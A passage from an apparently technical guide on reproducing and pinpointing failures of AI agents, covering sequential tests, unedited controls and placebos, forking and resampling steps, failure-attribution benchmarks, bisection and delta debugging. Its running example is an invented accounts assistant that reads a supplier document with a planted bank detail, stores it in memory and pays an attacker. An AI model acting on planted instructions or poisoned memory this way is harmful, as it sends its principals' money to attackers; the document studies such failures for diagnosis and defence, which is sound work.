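To decide between failure rates of 0.7 and 0.2, the investigator keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each continuation that ends in the wrong payment adds 1.25, the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.2, and each one that doesn't subtracts 0.98, the natural logarithm of 0.8/0.3. For an error level of 0.125% in both directions, the investigator stops at +6.68 and concludes that the episode still fails, or stops at −6.68 and concludes that it no longer does. A test can end after as few as six continuations if all of them end in the wrong payment,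 or seven if none do. The average is 12 or 13 runs, so the 40 tests take about 500 runs instead of 1,320.

How many runs a sequential test saves depends on the case. Bhardwaj's example is an agent that should pass 90% of the time but may have fallen to 80%. According to the paper, a fixed-size test needs 109 runs, while a sequential test needs 52 if the agent has not become worse and 34 if it has. The paper's formulas give about 54 in both situations, so a saving of about half is more realistic for this example.

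If the true rate is near 0.45, the score moves up about as much as down, and the test can continue well past 33 runs. The number of runs therefore needs a cap, and Bhardwaj's framework has a suitable third verdict, "inconclusive", for tests that reach it. In a reduction, the cautious response to an inconclusive result is to keep the step. The investigator must not run five continuations, look at the result, and keep adding five more until the answer seems satisfactory, because this raises the error rate by an unknown amount.

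### The original rate and the unedited control

Holding every candidate to a fixed threshold, set relative to the original episode's failure rate, prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. They can add up if each candidate is compared only with the last accepted version. For example, if the search accepts any removal that lowers the failure rate by no more than ten percentage points from that version, five removals can each pass and together take the rate from 0.7 to 0.2. The result is a short episode that rarely fails.

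The measured failure rate of the last accepted version is also probably too high, since the search accepted it partly because its runs happened to fail often. The same is true of the final reduced episode, so its failure rate should come from new runs that the search didn't use.

The original rate comes from a control, which is a fork restored in the same way as the edited ones but left unedited. Without it, an investigator may credit an edit with an improvement that would have happened anyway. In Luan and colleagues' unguided reruns, 6.90% of failures turned into successes without any repair. In one of those successes, the system gave the accepted figure for how often it snows in Chicago on New Year's Eve but said it had relied on general historical patterns, not the required records. Conversely, of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39 failed at least once in three reruns with the same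 settings.

Canale and Soulis measured the effect by restoring saved states instead of rerunning whole episodes. They restored each of 62 failed runs to a random step, repeated the agent's original action, and let the agent continue. It then succeeded 27.7% of the time. They therefore score each proposed correction by its success rate minus that of a "placebo", which repeats the original action at the same step.

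Requiring more than one success is a weaker safeguard. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a system that improves agents' prompts and tools, counts a task as fixed only if the agent passes it twice. An unrepaired agent with a failure rate of 0.7 would meet that standard 9% of the time.

A control works best when it shares as much as possible with the edited replay. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) tested how the wording of one player's speeches affects agents in a social-deduction game. Because the model's answers varied from run to run, the experimenters ran an unedited control at every checkpoint. They also used the same stored model responses in the control and the edited replay up to the first rewritten speech, so the two could not differ by chance before the edit.

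When two kinds of edit are compared, each may need its own control. *Cleaning an Agent's History* compares two ways of telling an agent the correct value after it has stored a wrong one. One adds a truthful note from a third party, and the other falsifies the agent's record to show that it stored the correct value itself. The experimenters subtract a separate control from each result before comparing them, and all four versions start from the same environment state. Comparing the two edited versions directly would mix the effect of each edit with any difference between their baselines.

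A hosted model can change during the search, so the investigator should alternate continuations of the original episode with continuations of the changed ones, using the same step limit and checker for both. If the original's failure rate falls from 0.7 to 0.4 halfway through, the investigator has to measure that rate again and retest the removals accepted so far.

### Failures too rare or unstable to reduce

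Testing a change takes many more runs when the unedited episode rarely fails. Suppose the wrong payment happens in 10% of continuations and removing its cause would lower this to 2%. Telling these rates apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction takes about 90 runs, compared with 10 runs for rates of 70% and 20%. Forty such tests would need about 3,600 runs, and more to keep the overall chance of error low.

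Safer agents produce more of these cases. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the agent using GPT-5.4 had the lowest RTR@1, at 15.2%, but its RTR@3 was only 2.1%, so few of its failures happened every time. Benchmarks can leave unstable failures out, as Canale and Soulis do by keeping only failed runs that seldom succeed when restarted. Someone investigating a real incident often can't leave them out, because an error that causes a wrong payment in 1% of episodes still causes about 100 wrong payments in 10,000 episodes.

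If the replay is sound, the most useful remedy is often to fork the episode at a later step. The accounts assistant might pay the attacker in only 10% of continuations that start before it reads the document, but in 90% of those that start at step 31 with the note in memory. A search from step 31 then needs few enough runs to be practical. That search covers only what happens after the note returns to the history, so the investigator still has to establish why the agent saved the number. This takes one comparison, between runs with and without the planted line in the document. Spending a few hundred runs on that one question takes much less compute than a search that has to answer 40.

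When no fork point gives a usable rate, the investigator should report the rate and stop. If 60 faithful continuations produce no wrong payment, the true rate from that point is probably below 5%, and any reduction from there would depend mostly on noise. The budget is then better used to collect more failed episodes from the agent's normal work and check whether they share a document or a stored note.

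## Finding the step after which the agent rarely recovers

Once the accounts assistant repeats the wrong payment often enough from a restored state, an investigator can look for the steps that led to it. Forking the episode before each of its 40 steps and running 40 continuations from each fork would take 1,600 runs. It takes far fewer runs to have a language model identify the step that went wrong by reading the transcript, and then test only that step.

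### What a model can find by reading the transcript

Researchers have measured this ability since the 2025 benchmark Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each with a decisive mistake marked. Naagarajan and Streif report that the best methods in the benchmark's original paper found 25.5% of the marked steps for automatically generated teams and 8.8% for hand-built ones. Always naming the last step, without reading the run, finds 12% for the hand-built teams, more than the best method did. By 2026 the best published results had reached 52% and 28%, respectively.

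Current general-purpose models do about as well with a plain request. In *CatchBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 named the marked step in 45.2% of failed runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did so in 45.2% to 50.0% across repeated tests.

The labels in such benchmarks are judgments made in hindsight. *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor with 12,326 failed runs, gets its labels by experiment. Its builders replayed successful runs exactly up to some step and injected an error there. They kept only the runs that then failed, as *ReCast* (2026) explains, so there is good reason to think the marked step mattered.

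The drawback is that an injected error can look different from one the agent makes itself. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, tested models on 311 of these runs by ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. GPT-4.1 found 58.8% of the errors, Claude Sonnet 5 57.2% and o3 56.3%. A simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately found all 311. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows it hadn't found the book. The classifier found this error while seeing only one step at a time, even though spotting it should require comparing the two steps.

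Xu and Gao also trained two open models on the labels. Both scored at least 99.7%, apparently because this agent's written reasoning stops right after the injected error. When Xu and Gao added reasoning to the later steps, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its tests because accuracy on them is "nearly saturated". Cues like this one may partly explain that high accuracy.

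Real incidents are closer to the 55 natural failures in another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined. GPT-4.1 correctly identified the first faulty turn in 54.5% of those failures. A classifier that reads one turn at a time did so in only 20.0%, although it had beaten GPT-4.1 on injected errors. So reading the whole run helps, but GPT-4.1 still disagreed with the label almost half the time.

Any such percentage needs to be compared with the accuracy of a rule that ignores the content. Always picking the last step agrees with the labels 67% to 96% of the time on three of Naagarajan and Streif's own sets of runs, though Canale and Soulis treat that range as if it held for existing benchmarks in general. On Who&When, picking the best fixed position is right 12% to 16% of the time, and on a set of coding runs only 5%.

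A model's agreement with a label also doesn't show that the agent's chance of success fell at that step. Shen and colleagues found no drop at most of the steps that models marked. They also included ten successful runs among the failed ones, and GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra marked a mistake in eight of the ten. On the failed runs, only 7 of 188 answers from four models named the step where the chance of success fell most. In the runs that the team read closely, the chance usually fell when the agent adopted a wrong idea, often while reading a file. The models tended to mark a later step, where the agent stated the idea in full or acted on it.

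A model's nomination of a step is therefore a reason to fork the episode there, but it isn't evidence by itself. For the accounts assistant, a model might plausibly pick step 9, where the agent saves the false number, or step 37, where it pays.

### Failure rates along the episode

Forking at several steps shows how the risk of the wrong payment changed during the recorded run. A fork before step 9 restores the state just before the agent acts at step 9, so the agent makes that decision again. The rates below are invented, but they match those used earlier in this example.

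| Fork before step | What the agent did next in the recording | Continuations that pay the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Started the task | ██████████████ 70% |
| 6 | Read the supplier document | ██████████████ 70% |
| 9 | Saved the false number to memory | ██████████████ 70% |
| 10 | Carried on with other invoices | ██████████████████ 90% |
| 31 | Retrieved the saved note | ██████████████████ 90% |
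| 32 | Matched invoices, with the note in view | ███████████████████▌ 98% |
| 37 | Paid the invoice | ███████████████████▌ 98% |
| 38 | Filed the receipt | ████████████████████ 100% |

The rate starts at 70% because the agent saves the number in about 76% of continuations, and 90% of those end in the wrong payment, compared with 5% of the rest (0.76 × 90% + 0.24 × 5% ≈ 70%). Saving the number at step 9 raised the rate to 90%, retrieving it at step 31 raised it to 98%, and paying at step 37 raised it to 100%.

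The rate doesn't change at step 6, where the false number entered the history, because the document is in the environment from the start and the agent reads it in nearly every continuation. A curve like this compares each recorded choice with what the agent usually does from the same point. It can't show how much the planted line contributed, because the line is present in every fork.

*Before the Fall* turns the comparison into a diagnostic. A prefix is the opening part of a run up to some step, and the paper compares the failure probability from a prefix with that from the start:

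Δ(t) = P(failure, continuing after step t) − P(failure, starting from step 1)

The minimal failing prefix is the shortest prefix for which this difference is clearly large. For the accounts assistant, Δ is zero up to step 8, 20 points after step 9, and 28 points after step 31. If the investigator requires a difference of at least 15 points, the minimal failing prefix is the first nine steps.

The paper's experiments used small open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families on simulated tasks with calendars, refunds, files and inventory. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had a prefix that raised the risk. Another 5 were start-state failures, in which the agent was likely to fail from the beginning, so there was no later step to find. The remaining 7 were unstable under replay and therefore inconclusive.

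The experimenters then introduced soft faults, such as a false bank detail in memory, which alter the evidence, the memory or a tool's arguments without directly breaking a rule of the task. Of the 50 resulting traces, only 7 had a prefix that raised the risk, while 20 were start-state failures and 23 were unstable. This suggests that a false memory entry may be hard to trace to one step, though the models may be part of the reason. Δ has little room to rise when an agent already fails most of the time from the start, and it should have more room with a more capable agent.

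Shen and colleagues measured curves for 47 failed coding runs by a larger open model, Qwen3.6-27B. They call a failure a cliff if a single drop accounts for at least half of the total loss, and erosion otherwise. The accounts assistant's failure is a cliff because 20 of the 30 points lost came at step 9. Of the 47 real failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. A smaller model gave a similar split, with 20 cliffs and 40 erosions. So an investigator may find that no single step accounts for most of the loss.

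The largest drop in success rate came early, typically 28% of the way through the run, and the step where it occurred was usually a read. In one run, a file search at step 6 turned the agent toward the wrong part of the program. The agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before that step and in none of 32 started after it.

The team also located a point of no return, the earliest step from which they were 95% confident that the agent would succeed less than 15% of the time. All 47 runs had such a point, a median of six steps after the largest drop. Its location was more stable than that of the largest drop, because finding it doesn't require picking the biggest of several small drops.

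To test whether the measurements were useful, the experimenters stopped runs when the curves favored a fresh start and restarted the task with the number of steps that remained. The new attempts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if the original runs had continued. Restarting where a model had marked the first mistake would have lowered the overall success rate, partly because the models would also have interrupted runs that were going well.

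In their design, each continuation had only the steps left over from the original limit, and 31% of them ran out. Running out counts as a failure in a coding task, but in a safety investigation of the accounts assistant it would count as avoiding the wrong payment, which would make late forks look safer than they are. Each fork therefore needs enough steps to finish the job.

### Letting the agent decide again

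Shah tests step k by resampling it, which means keeping the recorded actions before it, having the same model choose again at that step, and letting it continue to the end. The model chooses from the same situation as before, so only random sampling can change its choice. If the recorded run failed and 30% of the new continuations avoid failure, resampling has an effect of 30 percentage points.

Resampling one step also resamples all the later ones. For example, at step 2 the accounts assistant lists the month's invoices, which has no bearing on the bank details. Resampling step 2 still avoids the wrong payment 30% of the time, because the agent gets another chance to leave the false number out of memory at step 9. Steps 1 to 9 all have the same 30-point effect, while step 31 has an effect of only 10 points. Ranking the steps by effect size would therefore put listing the invoices level with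 saving the false number at step 9, and both well ahead of retrieving it at step 31.

Shah places the point of commitment at the latest step where the confidence interval for the effect still excludes zero. With 100 continuations from each fork, the investigator would see about 10 safe outcomes from step 31 and about 2 from each later step up to 37. The interval excludes zero for step 31 but not for those later steps, so the point of commitment is step 31.

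The answer depends on how many continuations the investigator runs. With 1,000 from each fork, even a 2% chance of a safe outcome would be measurable, and the rule would move on to step 37. It is better to decide beforehand the smallest chance that counts, say 5%, so that running more continuations makes the answer more certain without changing the threshold.

Shah tested the rule on a synthetic three-step process with a known answer, and it correctly identified the decision planted at the middle step. This is a useful check of the arithmetic, but the case is easy because the most important decision was also the last chance to avoid the failure. In the accounts assistant's episode, the two are 22 steps apart.

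The investigator can find where the risk rose most by subtracting the failure rates of neighboring forks, as Shen and colleagues do. The rate is 70% before step 9 and 90% after it, so the recorded choice at step 9 raised it by 20 points. The same subtraction gives zero for step 2, because both neighboring forks leave the later decisions open. Comparing forks this way takes more runs, since both rates are uncertain and the difference may be small. Shah also has a method for dividing responsibility among steps that jointly cause a failure.

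### Replacing a step with a better one

Resampling shows what the agent might have done on its own, but an investigator may want to know whether a particular correction would have prevented the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose three small corrections for each candidate step, then substitutes each one and works out what would follow. A step scores 1 if any of the three turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Of the corrections that work, the method keeps the one that changes the fewest words, which helps pinpoint what was wrong with the step.

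They found a working correction for 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%. But they re-executed the corrected run only for the programming tasks. For the mathematics, web search and medical browsing tasks, a model predicted the outcome, so 354 of the 555 repairs rest on predictions. For the accounts assistant, this would mean asking a model to predict whether the agent would have paid the attacker, which is what the investigator is trying to find out.

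The score is also too high when the agent behaves randomly. If the investigator replaced step 2 with three harmless variations and let the agent continue once from each, there would be a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) that at least one continuation would avoid the wrong payment. Step 2 would then score 1, the same as a step whose correction works every time. This matters less when the rest of the run is a fixed program, as in the programming tasks. With a live agent, each replacement needs several continuations and a control.

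### One replacement and a placebo

Canale and Soulis's ReplayRCA includes the control in its score. A model is given a complete failed run from a simulated online shop and told that it failed, but not why. The model must name one step and a different action to take there. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, executes the new action, and lets the original agent continue on its own five times.

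The placebo, which repeats the original action, also gets five continuations. Canale and Soulis call the difference between the two success rates causal repair. The diagnosing model can't pass advice to the agent, because the software discards explanations and shortens other free text. Without this precaution, the model could write the solution into an email subject line, and almost any step could then appear decisive.

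The test set contains 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each. A failure was included only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and succeeded in no more than 20% of continuations from its first irreversible action, such as a refund. Continuations from that action succeeded 3.5% of the time on average, compared with the 27.7% measured from random steps. An agent's chance of recovering without help evidently depends a lot on where the replay starts, so a control run from one step can't replace a control run from another.

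The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, achieved a causal repair of 51.3 points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. No difference between any two models remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking means little. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, but the experimenters ran the Claude models below their highest reasoning setting, and the smallest Claude model gained 15.2 points at a higher setting. Every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 failures. Correcting one action can't fix a run that contains several independent mistakes.

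The experimenters also forced GPT-6.1 Sol to make its correction at the last step of every run, which lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1. When models chose the last step themselves, however, 90% of the continuations succeeded, mainly in runs that were missing only one action at the end.

The model that agrees most often with other models about the step isn't necessarily the best at repairing the run. GPT-6 Astra chose the same step as most other models in 87% of cases, more than any other model, but ranked eighth for repair. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.43. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8, so this is weak evidence about how closely the two abilities are related.

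Still, agreement between models is of some use in deciding which step to test first. Corrections at the step most other models chose had an average repair of 48.1 points, compared with 30.5 for corrections at other steps, although the two groups cover different failures. Asking one model once is less dependable. GPT-6 Luna named the same step in 74% of the runs when asked a second time.

A small difference can have a large effect. In one 44-step run, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and failed because its email was missing or incomplete.

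| Diagnosing models | Step | Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with the placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, including Grok 4.7 | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
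| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Gemini chose a step next to the one most models chose, but its correction made matters worse. The agent had refunded the right amount, or at least an amount that still allowed the task to succeed, and only needed to write the email again.

In the placebo column, the agent repeats the recorded action and is then free to write a new email. It succeeded in three of five runs after repeating the refund at step 42, but in none of five after repeating the action at step 34. The difference may be chance, with so few runs, or the earlier restart may have given the agent more refunds to get wrong.

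### Three different steps for the same payment

The person investigating the accounts assistant could run the same kind of test on four steps. In this invented table, the placebo repeats the recorded action, so its failure rate is also the failure rate of a fork just after that step.

| Step | Corrected action | Wrong payments with the placebo | With the correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
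| 6 | Open the supplier register before the document | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| 9 | Save a reminder that the bank change is unverified, without the number | 90% | 15% | 75 points |
| 31 | Open the register instead of the memory store | 98% | 10% | 88 points |
| 37 | Pay the genuine account | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

Suppose a correction rescues the run if it brings wrong payments below 20%. Step 9 is then the earliest of these four steps where a correction rescues it. Opening the register at step 6 helps only a little, because the agent then reads what looks like a newer bank detail and saves it anyway.

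Step 31 is the last step from which the agent has a worthwhile chance of avoiding the wrong payment on its own. It does so in 10% of continuations from that step, for instance by checking the register without being told to. After it retrieves the note, the rate falls to 2%.

The best single repair is at step 37, where paying the genuine account prevents the wrong payment every time. But the investigator has to supply the correct account number and the agent contributes nothing, so this success is consistent with almost any explanation of what went wrong earlier.

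These answers are compatible because they come from different experiments. The first depends on what a well-informed person would have done, the second on how this agent tends to behave, and the third on what one action can achieve. Canale and Soulis make a similar point about an agent that doesn't read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the amount can repair the run, and their score accepts both. They conclude that a study of why agents fail also needs other evidence.

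An investigator should therefore state the test along with the step, as in "Step 31 was the last point at which the agent had at least a 5% chance of avoiding the payment." Someone else can check that claim. Without the test, the claim that step 31 caused the payment can't be checked, because another investigator could say the same of step 9 with equally good data.

### When bisection works

If the failure rate never falls during the run, the investigator can use bisection instead of testing every step. Bisection tests the middle of a range and keeps the half that must contain the change. To find where the accounts assistant's failure rate first passes 80%, the investigator would fork the run before steps 19, 10, 5, 7, 8 and 9, which takes 6 forks instead of 40. The rate is 90% at the first two forks and 70% at the other four, so it passes 80% at step 9.

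About 40 continuations are enough to tell whether a fork is above or below 80% with a 5% chance of error, so six forks take about 240. An error at any fork sends the search into the wrong half, and later forks can't correct this. The chance of at least one error across the six forks is about 26%, so the two final neighbors are worth testing again with new runs before reporting anything.

Bisection can mislead even when every measurement is accurate. Suppose the agent had opened the supplier register at step 12 and seen the genuine number, but the summary at step 22 had left it out. The failure rate might rise to 90% after step 9, fall to 20% after step 12, and return to 90% after step 22. The first fork, before step 19, would have a low failure rate. The search would then discard all earlier steps and end at step 22, with no sign that saving the wrong number at step 9 had also mattered.

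Clear recoveries of this sort seem to be uncommon. Shen and colleagues found them in 2 of their 47 curves, though their forks were too far apart to detect every brief one. They reduced the risk by first running eight continuations at every fifth step up to step 50 and every tenth step after that. They then bisected between neighboring forks whose success rates differed by at least 25 points. With only eight runs each, two forks with the same true success rate of 50% will show a drop that large by chance about 23% of the time, so the team ran further continuations, up to 32 at each end of the largest drop.

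Even so, when the researchers simulated the search on their measured curves, it named the right step in only 28% of attempts and came within three steps in 47%, using an average of 276 continuations. Erosion accounts for much of this, because when there are several small drops, chance decides which one looks largest. Starting from the step that GPT-6.1 Sol had nominated hardly helped. The search confirmed that step in 40 of 940 simulations, and the average number of continuations fell only to 255.

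Bisection works for finding the step where the failure rate crosses a fixed level. That includes the point of commitment, once the investigator has chosen the level that defines it. Bisection doesn't work for finding the best correction, because a repair can work at one step, fail at the next and work again later. In ReplayRCA, average repair was 47 points for steps in the first quarter of a run, 27 in the third quarter and 90 at the final step. Each proposed correction therefore needs its own test and placebo.

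When a failure builds up gradually, reporting a range of steps is usually more accurate than reporting a single step. If the accounts assistant's rate had risen gradually from 70% to 90% between steps 6 and 22, the investigator could report those two measurements and say that the runs did not distinguish among the steps in between. That range is also a practical place to start shortening the episode, because removing material there is most likely to change the outcome.

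## Removing steps with delta debugging

Even after learning which steps raised the risk, someone who wants to rerun the accounts assistant's wrong payment still has 40 steps to work through, most of them ordinary bookkeeping. Delta debugging automatically removes parts of a failing case and keeps each removal only if the failure still occurs. Hildebrandt and Zeller published the standard algorithm, ddmin, in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* (2000). They added a way to find a small difference between a failing case and a working one in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002).

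### How ddmin works

ddmin needs a list of elements and a test. The test has three possible outcomes: the failure occurs, it doesn't occur, or the result is unresolved because the shortened case didn't run properly. The full list must fail, and the empty list must not. The search then goes as follows.

1. Split the list into n parts of roughly equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each part alone. If one of them still fails, discard everything else and start again with that part split in two.
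3. If no part fails alone, remove one part at a time and test what remains (the part's complement). If a complement still fails, continue with it, split into n − 1 parts so that the parts keep their size.
4. If no complement fails either, double n and repeat. Stop when every part is a single element and no removal leaves a failing list.

ddmin stops only after it has tried removing each remaining element by itself and found no version that still fails, so its result is 1-minimal however the elements interact. This guarantee depends on correct test outcomes. With an agent, whose behavior varies, the final round of single removals therefore deserves extra runs.

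In the worst case, ddmin takes n² + 3n tests for a list of n elements, or 1,720 for 40 steps. In the best case, only one element matters and every selection containing it fails, so ddmin is a binary search and takes at most 2 log₂ n tests, or about 10 for 40 steps.

In practice, the number of tests ddmin needs depends heavily on the input. Zeller fed a million random characters to a plotting program, which crashed, and ddmin found the single character responsible in 24 tests. For a 755-character program that crashed a C compiler, ddmin needed 733 tests to reduce it to 77 characters. This was far fewer than the worst case of about 572,000 tests, but progress was slow because most deletions left invalid C. An agent's episode is probably more like the C program, since its steps depend on one another.

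### The accounts assistant in eight blocks

Suppose the accounts assistant's work falls into eight blocks, and the investigator can leave any of them out of the assistant's instructions. The assistant lists the month's invoices in block 1 (steps 1 to 5), then reads supplier documents and saves notes in block 2 (steps 6 to 10). Blocks 3 to 7 cover other bookkeeping, with four steps each. The assistant looks up the supplier, pays the invoice and reports back in block 8 (steps 31 to 40).

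When blocks 2 and 8 are both present, the agent pays the attacker in 70% of runs, whatever else the investigator removes. With block 8 but not block 2, it does so in 5% of runs, and without block 8 it pays nobody. Each test uses the sequential stopping rule described earlier for distinguishing a 70% rate from a 20% rate. The rule takes 7 runs when the agent never pays the attacker, about 8 when it does so 5% of the time, and about 12 when it does so 70% of the time.

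| Test | Blocks kept | Still fails? | Agent runs | What ddmin does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 | No | 7 | |
| 2 | 5 6 7 8 | No | 8 | Splits the list into four parts |
| 3 | 1 2 | No | 7 | |
| 4 | 3 4 | No | 7 | |
| 5 | 5 6 | No | 7 | |
| 6 | 7 8 | No | 8 | Starts removing one part at a time |
| 7 | 3 4 5 6 7 8 | No | 8 | |
| 8 | 1 2 5 6 7 8 | Yes | 12 | Drops blocks 3 and 4 |
| 9 | 1 2 7 8 | Yes | 12 | Drops blocks 5 and 6, then splits into single blocks |
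| 10 | 1 | No | 7 | |
| 11 | 2 | No | 7 | |
| 12 | 7 | No | 7 | |
| 13 | 8 | No | 8 | Starts removing one block at a time |
| 14 | 2 7 8 | Yes | 12 | Drops block 1 |
| 15 | 2 8 | Yes | 12 | Drops block 7 and stops |

ddmin can stop after test 15 because tests 11 and 13 have already shown that neither remaining block fails alone. It reuses stored results in the same way several times along the way. The search takes about 129 agent runs and 2,100 agent steps, as many steps as 52 complete episodes.

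The investigator can avoid most of these runs. Seven of the tests leave out block 8, so no payment can happen and the investigator learns nothing from them. If the investigator keeps block 8 in every test and searches only the other seven blocks, there is just one needed block left to find, and ddmin becomes a binary search. It tries blocks 1 to 3 (still fails), then block 1 (doesn't fail), blocks 2 and 3 (still fails), and block 2 (still fails). Checking that block 8 alone doesn't fail brings the total to five tests and about 52 runs.

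For a list this short, the investigator could also delete each block in turn, which takes eight tests, or ten with a second check of the two remaining blocks. ddmin is worth its complexity on longer lists, where it can discard many elements at once.

### Shortening the history or the scenario

The eight-block search ran shortened scenarios, in which the agent started from the beginning with less to do and made all its own decisions. A shorter test restores the episode at a fixed late point, such as step 37, deletes some earlier steps from the history the agent sees, and lets the agent continue. Each run takes about four agent steps, compared with 15 to 40 for a scenario in which the payment can still happen.

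| What the investigator shortens | Cost of a run | What a surviving failure shows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The history shown at a fixed late point | A few agent steps | The agent didn't need to see the deleted steps | Their effects remain in the environment, and the history has gaps |
| The recorded actions, re-executed up to that point without the model | Tool calls, then a few agent steps | The failure didn't need the deleted actions or their effects | Later recorded actions may depend on deleted ones |
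| The scenario, run from the start | All the agent's steps | The shorter scenario produces the failure by itself | The agent may reach the same payment by a different route |

Shortening the history leaves the environment state as it was at step 37. If the investigator deletes steps 31 to 36, the agent no longer sees an account number. It will probably look up the supplier again, retrieve the same false note from memory and pay the attacker. Then ddmin would accept the deletion and might keep deleting until only the task instructions were left.

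The ddmin algorithm requires that the empty list not fail, so the investigator should test the empty history first. If the agent still pays the attacker with no history, that requirement is violated. The error is then in the environment state, and searching the history won't find it.

Deleting steps can also make the history inconsistent. The agent may find a receipt for something it never bought, or a reply to a question it never asked, and become more cautious as a result. The failure could then disappear even though the deleted step had nothing to do with the bank details.

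A shortened scenario has no such gaps, and another person can run it without the recording or any snapshots. But the agent may bypass the memory store, so the outcome checker may need the retrieval requirement described earlier.

A sensible order is to use shortened histories to get a rough idea of what matters, build a short scenario from what is left, and confirm it with new runs from the start. If the scenario doesn't reproduce the payment, the investigator should put back material that the history search removed.

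### Units that must go together

The Mozilla crash mentioned earlier shows why some items have to be removed together. ddmin kept three user actions: a keyboard shortcut for printing, pressing the mouse button, and releasing it. Releasing the button has no effect unless the user has pressed it. An agent's tool call and its result form the same kind of pair. A hosted model's API will usually reject a history that contains a result without the call that produced it, so the smallest unit to remove is a whole step.

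Dependencies can also span many steps. If the agent creates a file at step 11 and reads it at step 26, deleting only step 11 makes the recorded read impossible to re-execute. In a shortened history, the agent would see the contents of a file that no step created. The investigator can list what each step creates and uses, and remove a step together with everything that depends on it. This also handles the payment batch described earlier, because the search can remove the opening and closing steps together.

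Such a list will be incomplete, because an agent can rely on something it read without quoting it. When a shortened case breaks for a reason unrelated to the failure, the test should return "unresolved". If it returned "doesn't fail", ddmin would still keep the step, but the investigator wouldn't know that the step might be removable together with another step.

Units can also be nested. Hierarchical delta debugging arranges the input as a tree and reduces it level by level, so it can discard a whole branch without examining its contents. Zeller worked in two stages on the web page that crashed Mozilla when printed. ddmin first reduced 896 lines to one in 57 tests, then removed characters from that line until only one tag was left. For an episode, the levels could be blocks of work, then steps or documents, then the text inside them. Once the search has reduced the accounts assistant's scenario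 to blocks 2 and 8, only 15 of the original 40 steps remain.

### Testing the likeliest removals first

Many of ddmin's tests don't lead to a removal. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) counted the ones that did in *Deep Dive into Probabilistic Delta Debugging*. On large C programs that crashed compilers, keeping only a small part worked in 3 of 119,363 tests, because a fragment of a program rarely compiles. Retrying a removal that had failed earlier worked in 74 of 36,652. On XML files, which tolerate deletions better, keeping a small part worked about 6% of the time. In the eight-block search, skipping tests that keep one part and discard several others would have avoided 4 of the 15 tests without changing the result.

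Probabilistic delta debugging (ProbDD) avoids both kinds of wasteful test. It gives each element a probability of being needed and tries to remove the set with the largest expected gain:

expected gain = number of elements removed × chance that none of them is needed

If the failure disappears when ProbDD removes a set of elements, at least one of them was probably needed, so ProbDD raises the probability of each. For example, if it removes four elements with a probability of 0.25 each and the failure disappears, their probabilities rise to 0.37. If removing a single element makes the failure disappear, ProbDD sets that element's probability to 1 and never tries to remove it again.

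On benchmarks that every algorithm finished, Zhang and colleagues found that ProbDD needed 41.51% fewer tests and 28.53% less time than ddmin. But ProbDD doesn't guarantee a 1-minimal result, because removing one element can make another removable after the algorithm has stopped trying to remove it. This happened in 76 of 6,871 runs on the C programs (1.1%). Repeating the search until nothing more can be removed mostly solves the problem.

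ProbDD normally starts with equal probabilities, but an investigator could take the starting values from a model that has read the transcript. Suppose the model assigns blocks 2 and 8 a 0.8 probability of being needed for the failure, and each of the other six blocks 0.1. Removing the six unlikely blocks together has an expected gain of 3.2 blocks (6 × 0.9⁶), and adding a seventh would lower it to 0.7. The first test therefore keeps only blocks 2 and 8, and the failure still occurs. Two more tests show that neither block can be removed, so the search takes three tests and about 27 runs.

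This is a good use for transcript reading, which is too unreliable to count as evidence (see earlier sections). If the model had wrongly dismissed block 2, about eight runs of the first test would have produced no failure, and the search would have continued with revised probabilities. A bad guess leads to extra tests, but every removal is still tested.

### A precedent in distributed systems

The closest established work on long event sequences concerns distributed systems, in which many processes exchange messages over a network. In *Troubleshooting Blackbox SDN Control Software with Minimal Causal Sequences*, Scott, Wundsam and colleagues (2014) studied the software that controls how a computer network routes traffic. They looked for a minimal sequence of inputs, such as link failures, that still triggers a given bug. Their method does not depend on the software's programming language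 or require changes to the software, and they tried it on five control platforms.

Their problem resembles shortening an agent's scenario. An investigator can delete an outside input, but the system then generates its own internal messages, which may differ from the recording. The replay has to match new events to equivalent recorded ones even if details such as sequence numbers have changed. The same matching is needed when a fork of the accounts assistant pays the same invoice under a new payment reference.

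In a follow-up paper, *Minimizing Faulty Executions of Distributed Systems*, Scott, Panda and colleagues applied a tool called DEMi to Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent, and to Spark, a data-processing system. The shortened executions were between 1 and 4.6 times as long as the shortest possible ones. Agents are harder to replay than this software, so a reduced episode will probably also contain some unneeded material.

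### Delta debugging on prompts

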